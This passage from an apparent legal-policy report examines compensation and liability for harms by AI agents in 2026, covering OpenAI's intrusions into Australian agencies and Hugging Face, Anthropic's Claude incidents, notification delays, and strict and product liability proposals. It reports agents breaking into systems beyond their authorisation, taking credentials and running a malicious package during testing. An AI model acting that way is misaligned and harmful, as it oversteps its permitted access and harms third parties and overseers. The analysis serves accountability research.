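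Mauri proposes a narrower treaty that would cover only autonomous weapons and be modelled partly on the Space Liability Convention. States would remain responsible under the ordinary rules for errors they should have prevented, and the treaty would set strict testing requirements. Strict liability would apply to false positives. Victims might be able to apply directly to a claims commission, without waiting for their government to take up the case. Mauri calls the idea "killer pays", after the environmental principle that the polluter pays.

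Mauri also considers applying existing law more broadly. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated the right to life of people killed in a school shooting because the police had not confiscated the gunman's weapon beforehand, even though there was no known immediate threat to the victims. A court could be equally demanding of armies that use autonomous weapons. But this would not apply to states that have not accepted the jurisdiction of such courts, such as the United States, China, Russia and Israel, and it would strain the law more than a new treaty would.

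Mauri concedes the most practical objection, which is that the states most likely to use autonomous weapons are the least likely to sign. Iraq accepted liability after losing a war, but a military power has little reason to accept it in advance.

Some people also worry that a state could treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. Mauri replies that paying would not release the state from its duty to take precautions, because the ordinary rules would still apply. That is right in principle, but the state would hold the logs needed to tell a false positive from carelessness. It would have an incentive to call its errors false positives and pay, to avoid a finding that it broke the law. An independent commission would therefore need access to the evidence even when the state had agreed to pay.

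Limiting liability to autonomous weapons could also distort the choice between weapons. Suppose an autonomous missile kills two civilians per hundred strikes and a missile aimed by a person kills four, all through reasonable errors. Under Mauri's treaty the state would pay for the two deaths but not the four, so it would have a financial reason to choose the more dangerous missile. Crootof's proposal avoids this because it covers every weapon. But it would cost states far more, and an enemy might place civilians near military targets to increase the compensation a state owes.

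### Whether the deployer bears the cost

When one state compensates another, the organisation that caused the harm does not necessarily pay anything. Iraq paid compensation out of its oil revenue, so the money came from the Iraqi public. If the United States paid a foreign government for an American company's intrusion, taxpayers would pay unless the government could recover the money from the company.

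Recovery needs a legal basis, such as a statute, a licence condition or a clause in a government contract. Without one, the government would have to prove negligence, just as the victim would. A state that followed the ILC's 2006 principles would avoid this, because the operator would be liable to the victims from the start.

The state is the deployer of an autonomous weapon, but compensation may still come from a general fund and not from the budget of the force that chose to use the weapon. The American payment for Flight 655 came from the Judgment Fund, so it did not reduce the Navy's budget. A government that wanted its commanders to take account of such costs would have to charge compensation to the military's budget. It might also seek a contribution from the manufacturer, but the purchase contract would need to provide for this.

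## Amends offered by AI companies

When OpenAI apologised to Australia in September 2026, it offered help from its own resources, and the American government played no part. Other victims of that year's intrusions have also dealt directly with the companies. They have received apologies, technical help and published reports, but no AI company has publicly offered any of them money.

### OpenAI's apology to Australia

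In June, during training and testing, OpenAI's models got into the systems of three Australian government agencies and tried to get round the access controls of a fourth. The worst case was at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A model looking for figures on skin medicines broke into a Medicare statistics portal and took internal files and login credentials, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The other agencies were the Victorian health department, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes. It has since told Australia about a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

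OpenAI promised the affected agencies "dedicated support", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported. It also promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company. By the end of the year, the taskforce is to propose better rules for reporting such incidents and ways to secure government systems. OpenAI also promised Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence.

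OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6, with one change. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) had said that its models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". Kwon told the committee that they had done so in ways they were "not directed to". OpenAI had first conceded that the models lacked permission, which is central to most hacking offences, but Kwon conceded only that nobody had told them to do it. The change may not have been deliberate.

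The apology carried little risk in an Australian civil court. Since 2002, New South Wales has barred courts in most civil cases from treating an apology as an admission, even if the apology accepts fault. That protection does not cover criminal cases, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). California's equivalent law protects expressions of sympathy for people hurt in accidents but not statements of fault, so the plaintiffs in the two California suits could try to use the apology against OpenAI.

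### Whether credits count as compensation

OpenAI chose the form and amount of its offer. It had announced the fund in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* on September 3, a week before it told Services Australia about the breach. The fund mostly offers subsidised access to OpenAI's own cybersecurity models and products, with training and technical support. Australian businesses that no agent affected can also receive the credits. Neither Stanciuc nor The Straits Times reported how much of the fund would go to Australia.

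Compensation is meant to put victims back where they were before the harm, and credits do this only to the extent that they replace something the victim would have bought anyway. Suppose an agency spends $300,000 cleaning up after an intrusion and receives credits with a list price of $300,000. If it had planned to spend $50,000 on such tools, it saves $50,000 and still bears $250,000 of the cleanup cost. The extra tools may be useful, but the agency cannot use them to pay its staff. The credits also cost OpenAI less than their list price, and the agency may become a paying customer when they run out.

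American courts have faced this problem in class actions, where companies used to settle claims with coupons that few customers redeemed. Since 2005, a federal judge has had to hold a hearing and find a coupon settlement fair before approving it. Any part of the lawyers' fee that is based on the coupons must reflect the value of those redeemed. By that standard, the Australian credits are worth only what the agencies use, regardless of the value OpenAI assigns them. The credits may still prevent a later breach, so they are a reasonable contribution to public security, but they are a poor substitute for paying the agencies' costs.

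OpenAI's spending on its own review of its agents' past activity is far more definite, at more than $500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). The review benefits victims, since it uncovered the Australian intrusions, but they receive none of that money.

### Hugging Face's two demands

Unlike the Australian agencies, Hugging Face told OpenAI what it wanted. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded that OpenAI publish the agents' full traces, a record of every action they took, so that researchers could study them. He also demanded that OpenAI commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

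Delangue tied the $100 million to those defences, not to his company's losses from the attack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 of their actions. Commercial AI tools would not process the attack code, so the company ran an open Chinese model on its own systems, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

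By July 27 OpenAI had agreed to neither demand, but it has since met part of the first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's technical report in August contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning". The independent report by METR and Redwood Research did quote the agents, so the public has seen extracts chosen by others, which is less than Delangue asked for.

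There are good reasons not to publish full traces, which would contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. Anthropic likewise withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered. These reasons are weaker for withholding records from the victim, which could receive them in confidence.

No agreement on the computing power has become public. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since OpenAI's review would cost $100 million over 200 days at its October rate. The Daybreak fund is ten times the size of Delangue's demand, but OpenAI decides who benefits and mainly offers its own products. Hugging Face may also have less reason to press the demand now. Nvidia, which supplies chips to OpenAI, is buying Hugging Face for $13 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face* (2026).

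Some security researchers objected to Delangue's view that the attack was an industry-wide problem, and blamed human error in setting up OpenAI's test environment. If they are right, that weakens the case for a $100 million programme and strengthens the case for OpenAI simply paying Hugging Face's costs.

### Wikimedia and the organisations Claude entered

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has reported no offer of amends. It investigated its own records and published the results on October 5. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. Some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking service that Wikimedia hosts. They made millions of automated requests, which may have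 contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. Wikimedia found no evidence that they had stolen information from it.

OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico the same day that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, a non-profit should not necessarily have to pay for the harms. Wikimedia complained about this burden, because its staff and volunteers have to find and undo what the agents did. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford an investigation, and they are the least likely to sue because finding out what happened can cost more than the damage.

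Anthropic's offer was also modest. It said in July that it was working with the two organisations it had reached "to remediate", and did not mention payment. It promised to act as if it alone were responsible, but only for "the fixes", which were mostly changes to its own testing. The same promise about money would help a victim more. Under such a promise, Anthropic would pay the whole loss and then settle each company's share with Irregular, the testing firm, so the victim would not have to work out which of them was to blame.

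Anthropic counted the security company that had run Claude's malicious package among the three victims. Anthropic said it had informed the package registry, but did not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package.

### How long the victims waited

Victims cannot change stolen passwords or ask for help until they know about an intrusion. The table gives the dates the companies and Australian officials have made public.

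| Victim | Intrusion | Company knew | Company told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | June 19 | August 12 at the latest | September 10 |
| Victorian health department | June | Mid-August | September 10 |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | June | Mid-August | September 18 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Mid-August | September 24 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 |
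| Three organisations entered by Claude | April onwards | July 24 | July 27, with one not yet reached |
| Wikimedia | 2026, with an outage in May | Unknown | No notice reported |

Services Australia waited 83 days to hear about the breach, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 of them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released in parliament to trace what happened next. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, so the government caused part of the delay.

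The email also contained an apparent error. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later it said in its public apology that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have left its passwords unchanged. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI had learnt it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Sharing partial information is sensible if the company states what it doesn't yet know and corrects mistakes quickly.

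Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic did take only three days in July, but its earliest intrusions had gone unnoticed for about three months because nobody had searched the transcripts. Shortening that delay would have required a duty to look for intrusions, not just a duty to report known ones.

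The EU's AI Act demands more than American law, giving providers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026), but the report goes to a regulator, not the victim. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

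### What the offers have in common

The six questions used for the other ways of paying show how much of the process the companies control.

| Question | OpenAI and Australia | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the organisations Claude entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's review, then public criticism | An attack the victim had already detected | Anthropic's review |
| Proof | None required | None required, but OpenAI holds the full traces | None required |
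| Payer | OpenAI, partly through an existing fund | Nobody so far | Anthropic, through technical help |
| Amount | Set by OpenAI | $100 million in computing power requested, none agreed | Set by Anthropic |
| Release | None made public | None made public | None made public |
| Disclosure | Notices, a public statement and a hearing | Two reports, with extracts from the traces | A public report and one full transcript |

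Companies get releases by paying for them, and these companies have not paid, so the absence of releases is less generous than it looks. Without a release, victims can accept technical help and still sue, but they also have no contract they could use to enforce a vague promise of support. If a company later offers cash in private, it will almost certainly ask for a release and may also ask for confidentiality.

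### The Cruise settlement

In an earlier case, a company paid a large sum for an autonomous system's mistake without admitting liability. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, as it was designed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet.

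Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports in May 2024. The company did not publicly admit liability. She was in a much stronger position than a hacked company because her injuries were physical and a jury would have seen the video.

Cruise handled disclosure poorly after one of its driverless cars hit and dragged a pedestrian. It told reporters that the car had stopped after the collision but left out the dragging. It played video of the crash to regulators, but connection problems interrupted some of the showings and its staff did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 under an agreement with prosecutors over a false report.

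Those penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the settlement, but losing the permits stopped Cruise's driverless service. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition. The concealment was therefore not the only reason, but it probably hurt Cruise more than the payment to the victim did.

### Early disclosure and offers in medicine

Before AI companies existed in their present form, hospitals had already tried admitting mistakes early. The University of Michigan's health system began its programme in 2001. When treatment injures a patient, the hospital investigates. If the care was unreasonable, staff tell the patient, apologise and offer compensation. If it was reasonable, they explain why and contest any claim.

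*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the hospital's records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim dropped from 1.36 years to 0.95. The monthly rate of spending on liability fell 59%, with similar falls in compensation to patients and legal costs.

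The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the whole change cannot be attributed to the programme. A 2018 study of Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes, also led by Kachalia, found smaller benefits. Claims and defence costs improved at some hospitals, and liability did not worsen at any of them. Both studies mainly measured benefits to the hospitals. Lower spending on compensation could mean that there were fewer injuries and fewer weak claims, or that injured patients settled for less.

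Apology laws are a cheaper attempt at the same result. Most American states have laws that keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial, although most protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested these laws using eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

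An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that apology laws sped up settlements and reduced payments, especially for severe injuries. But the study used a national database of claims that ended in a payment, which left out claims that patients dropped. The insurer's records also included dropped claims, so they are better evidence on whether apologies prevent lawsuits, though only for one specialty.

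The Michigan results and the apology-law results are compatible because a Michigan patient with a good claim receives an explanation and an offer of money, whereas an apology law changes only what a court may hear. A doctor who apologises under such a law may alert a patient to a mistake they had not suspected, and has nothing to offer when the patient asks for compensation. Alerting patients in this way would also explain the difference between the two groups of doctors, since a patient is more likely to notice a mistake in surgery than a missed diagnosis.

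### What carries over to AI companies

Many victims of AI agents, like the patient with the missed diagnosis, do not notice the harm until the company tells them. Disclosure therefore creates potential claimants, and the apology-law study suggests that a company that discloses and apologises but pays nothing may face more claims than one that keeps quiet. This is a reason to add an offer of money, and to make disclosure compulsory so that keeping quiet is not the cheaper choice.

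A large developer could copy much of the Michigan programme. It has the logs, can re-run the model to find out what went wrong, and can easily afford clean-up costs of a few hundred thousand dollars. It could also ask an outside expert to set the amount, which would answer the objection that the party at fault is deciding how much it owes.

Other features would be harder to copy. The hospital could sort good claims from bad ones because doctors broadly agree on what reasonable care is, but no such agreement yet exists on how to test AI agents. Its offers also replaced lawsuits that patients had a real chance of winning, whereas a company with only financial losses may not have a strong negligence claim. An AI developer might therefore never see the savings that persuaded Michigan to continue.

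Michigan's health system also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could admit fault and pay without asking anyone. A developer with enough cash could do the same. A small firm that uses an AI agent would usually need its insurer's consent.

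## Strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products

An AI company that offers amends decides for itself whether to pay and how much. Strict liability removes that choice, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts first developed it for a small group of dangerous activities, and a related form later developed for defective products. Both protect people and physical property much better than data, so they are poorly suited to the intrusions of 2026. Several lawyers and campaigners want legislatures to extend strict liability to advanced AI.

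### From Rylands v. Fletcher to section 20

The rule for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a case about a flooded coal mine in Lancashire. In 1860 a mill owner, John Rylands, had contractors build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water ran down the shafts and flooded a nearby mine that Thomas Fletcher worked. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. The judges held that a person who collects something on his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril", but they limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

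The facts resemble Anthropic's July incidents. In both, an outside firm prepared the containment and left an opening, its client did not notice, and something dangerous got out. But English courts later limited the rule to harm to other people's land. Australia's highest court merged it into negligence in 1994, so it would not help the Australian agencies.

American courts applied the idea more widely, above all to blasting and the storage of explosives. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers, summarises state law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. The 1977 version lists six factors for a court to weigh, including how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, and how valuable the activity is to the community. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, published in 2010, has just two conditions:

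- The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- The activity is not one of common usage.

If an activity meets both, the victim still has to prove that it caused the harm and that the harm was of the kind that makes it dangerous. In a 1954 Washington State case, blasting scared the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The state's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because people regard blasting as dangerous for its debris and shock waves, not for its effect on nervous mink. The harm must also be physical, which means injury, illness, death, or damage to land or tangible property.

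### Whether running an AI agent meets the test

Strict liability would help the victim of an AI agent's attack most by making causation easier to prove. Under section 20, the victim would only have to show that the agent did the damage, not that a missing precaution would have prevented the attack. The developer's own announcement may be enough to prove that the agent did it.

The condition about reasonable care is harder to meet, especially for victims with the best evidence of carelessness. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and a railway company sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful handling would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. Anthropic could similarly argue that a sealed network would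 have prevented the July intrusions. But that argument comes close to admitting negligence, so victims have good reason to plead both strict liability and negligence. The condition is easier to meet when a model gets out through an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, although disconnecting the machines completely might have stopped even them.

A court would also have to decide how significant the risk was. Anthropic's tests rarely led to an intrusion, and none of the intrusions injured anyone. But a risk can be highly significant if the possible harm is severe enough, for instance if an agent could just as easily have entered a hospital's network.

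Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how a court describes it. Using an AI agent is now ordinary, but very few companies run models without safeguards to test how well they can hack. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers become able to build them, which would make it increasingly hard to call AI development uncommon. The small number of leading AI developers would not be decisive, because the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common even where a town has only one supplier.

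Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A developer testing its own agent is therefore more exposed to liability under the rule than one whose customer is running the agent.

The physical harm requirement alone would defeat the claims of most victims of the 2026 intrusions, because an agent that copies a database does not damage tangible property. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for applying strict liability to AI but concedes that courts have traditionally used it for injuries and property damage, not financial loss and data theft. He thinks a court might extend it, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects.

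### Software and American product liability

Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they took care, but the victim has to prove the defect. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect affects every item of the type. A warning defect is the lack of a proper warning.

A model that explains away the evidence has the same flaw in every copy, so its victim would usually have to prove a design defect. In many states, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For the Claude incidents, the alternative might be a model trained to stop when it finds signs that a target is real. Experts would then argue about whether such training works and how much less useful it would make the model. Although the claim is called strict liability, it would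 require much the same evidence as a negligence claim.

According to Ramakrishnan, no US state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and services come under ordinary negligence law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over a chatbot after her son's suicide. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

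The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, considers this uncertainty a burden on victims. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill drafted for the institute, would define frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would create a similar right to sue under federal law.

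A clear answer would not necessarily help Hugging Face or the organisations that Claude entered, because product liability normally applies to things a business sells or distributes, and the developers were testing these models themselves. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability also excludes stolen models and many open-source releases.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, classes software as a product however it is supplied, settling a question that American courts have left open. It treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer and exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. AI systems already on sale stay under the old rules unless they are modified so substantially that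 the law treats them as new products.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. Victims who present a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of the defendant's evidence. The court then has to presume a defect in any of these situations:

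- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule whose purpose was to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

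These rules would help someone injured by an AI agent far more than current American law would. A developer that kept its logs secret would risk losing the case, and an agent that attacked a stranger's computer during routine office work would look like an obvious malfunction. But the developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence, and how often it succeeds will matter a great deal for AI, because developers regularly discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

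Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim. A family may therefore have a claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but a company has no claim if an agent copies its customer records.

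Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but they may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have helped businesses too, because it covered claims based on fault.

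### The case for strict liability for advanced AI

AI companies themselves say that their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that guardrails against this are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, reasons that some risk therefore remains even when everyone is careful, as it does with dynamite. Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Judges and juries would not have to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

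Henson (2024) gives a related reason in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. AI developers do not fully know what their systems will do or how they produce their results, so a victim would struggle to prove what a careful developer should have foreseen. Henson's main example is a widely used tool that predicts which patients need extra care and favoured White patients over Black ones. She argues that the tool could pass the six-factor test in the 1977 Restatement, but she would drop the factors on common usage and on whether the activity suits its location, because hospitals everywhere use the tool and software has no particular location. Henson would limit strict liability to certain dangerous uses of AI and to injuries to people, land or personal property. She would also require insurance modelled on the American scheme for nuclear power.

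The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. He would add them because some AI disasters would be too large for any company to pay for afterwards. A developer whose model caused a small accident would pay more if the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe.

A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that companies tend to do too much of an activity when other people bear part of its cost, and that strict liability would simply make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute, which also supports strict liability, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the design, training and safety decisions are "locked inside" a few companies.

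The argument about proof is the most persuasive one when nobody admits fault. Even California's attorney general struggled to get evidence from OpenAI, and an ordinary company would probably do no better without a lawsuit. Strict liability solves only part of this problem, because a victim who does not know whose agent broke in still needs evidence that only the developer may have.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

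Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a bill that the institute published in July for state legislatures to adopt. In the full text, Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, declares developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be liable without proof of fault, but only for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

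- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state's security, economy, public health or safety
- property damage of more than $1 billion

Deaths, injuries and property damage can come from a single event or add up over 12 months. For deaths and injuries, the total includes harm from all of one developer's models. A hundred unconnected fatal accidents in a year would therefore count, so the bill covers more than "catastrophic" usually means.

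The bill defines a frontier AI developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that develops or controls a frontier model. Tsalidis put the figure in square brackets so that each state can change it. The threshold applies to the developer, although the institute's summary describes it as a threshold for models. A smaller model from the same company would therefore also be covered if it could work across several domains and was capable of catastrophic harm. A company that had never exceeded the threshold would not be covered, even if its model was equally dangerous.

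All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly liable, and one that paid the victim could recover the others' shares from them. Deployers, universities, cloud providers and suppliers of evaluation tools would be exempt from the bill, though not from other laws. If one of Anthropic's tests with Irregular had caused a catastrophe, for instance, Anthropic would probably have had to pay the victims, who could still have sued Irregular for negligence. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers or to force victims into arbitration. Nor could they defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

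Under the bill, a developer that releases a model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm over the next five years, including harm from versions that other people modify. The foreseeability requirement brings back some of the argument about what the developer should have known. This clause and the exemptions also refer to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines, so a court would have to decide whether it means the same as "frontier" models.

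Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure was involved. The bill does not cap compensation or require developers to carry insurance, so victims of a catastrophe could win more than the developer can pay.

Thresholds this high also create an arbitrary boundary. If a developer's models killed 99 people in a year, each family would have to prove negligence or a defect, but one more death would remove that requirement for all 100 families. None of the known intrusions of 2026 came near the thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage, and copying files would probably not count as a significant disruption of infrastructure.

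The table applies the rules discussed so far to three invented accidents.

| Accident | Section 20 | EU directive | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent controlling a hospital's drug pumps kills one patient | Possible, if the court considers the activity abnormally dangerous | Yes, if the agent was defective | Only if the developer's models kill 100 people within 12 months |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Unlikely, because the files are not clearly tangible property | Yes, if the agent was defective | No |
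| An agent copies a company's customer records | No | No | No, unless it also disrupts critical infrastructure |

Other proposals would limit liability instead. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from lawsuits over large-scale harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill's definition of critical harm is close to the institute's and includes the death or serious injury of 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A negligent developer that had published the reports could therefore owe nothing for harm that would trigger strict liability under the institute's bill.

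### The SAFE AI Act and the CLAIM Act

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The representatives' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises safety requirements, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections.

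This clause describes the 2026 intrusions better than section 20 or the model bill. Nobody at Anthropic intended its models to enter a real company's systems, and the companies were third parties. The word "unintended" would probably also exclude cases where a user deliberately told a model to attack someone. Much would depend on the final wording, particularly whether it allowed a hacked company to recover purely financial losses. OpenAI might argue that an agent told to pass a hacking test was doing what its developer intended, even if it chose the wrong target.

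The bill has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In November, the sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text.

Representative Lori Trahan made a narrower proposal, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

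### Lost benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they cannot charge for all the good. In negligence, a court can count benefits to the public when it decides whether a risk was reasonable, but under strict liability those benefits do not affect the result. A medical chatbot may help thousands of patients and still suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis that leads to a death. A developer that had to pay for every such death might withdraw the chatbot or make it too cautious to be useful.

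An old reply is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. An English court took this view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam engine set fire to a haystack. Ramakrishnan answers that markets do not reliably show which activities are worth keeping. Liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. It could also lead AI companies to prefer business customers to members of the public, some of whom have mental health problems that make harm more likely.

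Weil and the economist Steven Shavell instead propose keeping strict liability and subsidising activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for AI, because a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to block any answer that might lead to a claim. To change that, a government would have to subsidise specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which would require an unusual amount of expertise.

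This objection is strong for chatbots that give advice, because the user asks for the information and decides what to do with it. It is weaker for an agent that harms a stranger. Testing models for dangerous abilities benefits the public, and a developer cannot charge the public for it. But on the invented figures used earlier for the Hand formula, compensating every victim would have added only about $21 to the cost of each of Anthropic's test runs, which is unlikely to have stopped the tests.

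### Misuse by other people

Strict liability could also make a developer pay for what someone else does with its model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to steal from a digital wallet. In another example, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Few people would think the original developer should pay in either case. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that developers cannot foresee them all or easily insure against them.

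Advocates can answer by limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, which would include designing a new pathogen but not teaching people to program. Ramakrishnan accepts that this is an improvement but thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. One model might be able to attack power stations by itself, another to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third to find them only in simple code. These abilities differ in how much risk they create, and courts already weigh risk in negligence cases. Once such models are common, releasing another one may also help defenders more than attackers.

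The model bill sets the boundary after the fact, based on how much harm occurs. Courts would still have to decide whether a model was capable of catastrophic harm, but a catastrophe would usually prove that it was. This does not answer the objection about misuse. The institute's leading example is a model that helps someone make a bioweapon. A developer with excellent safeguards would still be liable if a determined terrorist got past them. Supporters would regard that as the purpose of the bill, since the victims did even less than the developer to create the risk.

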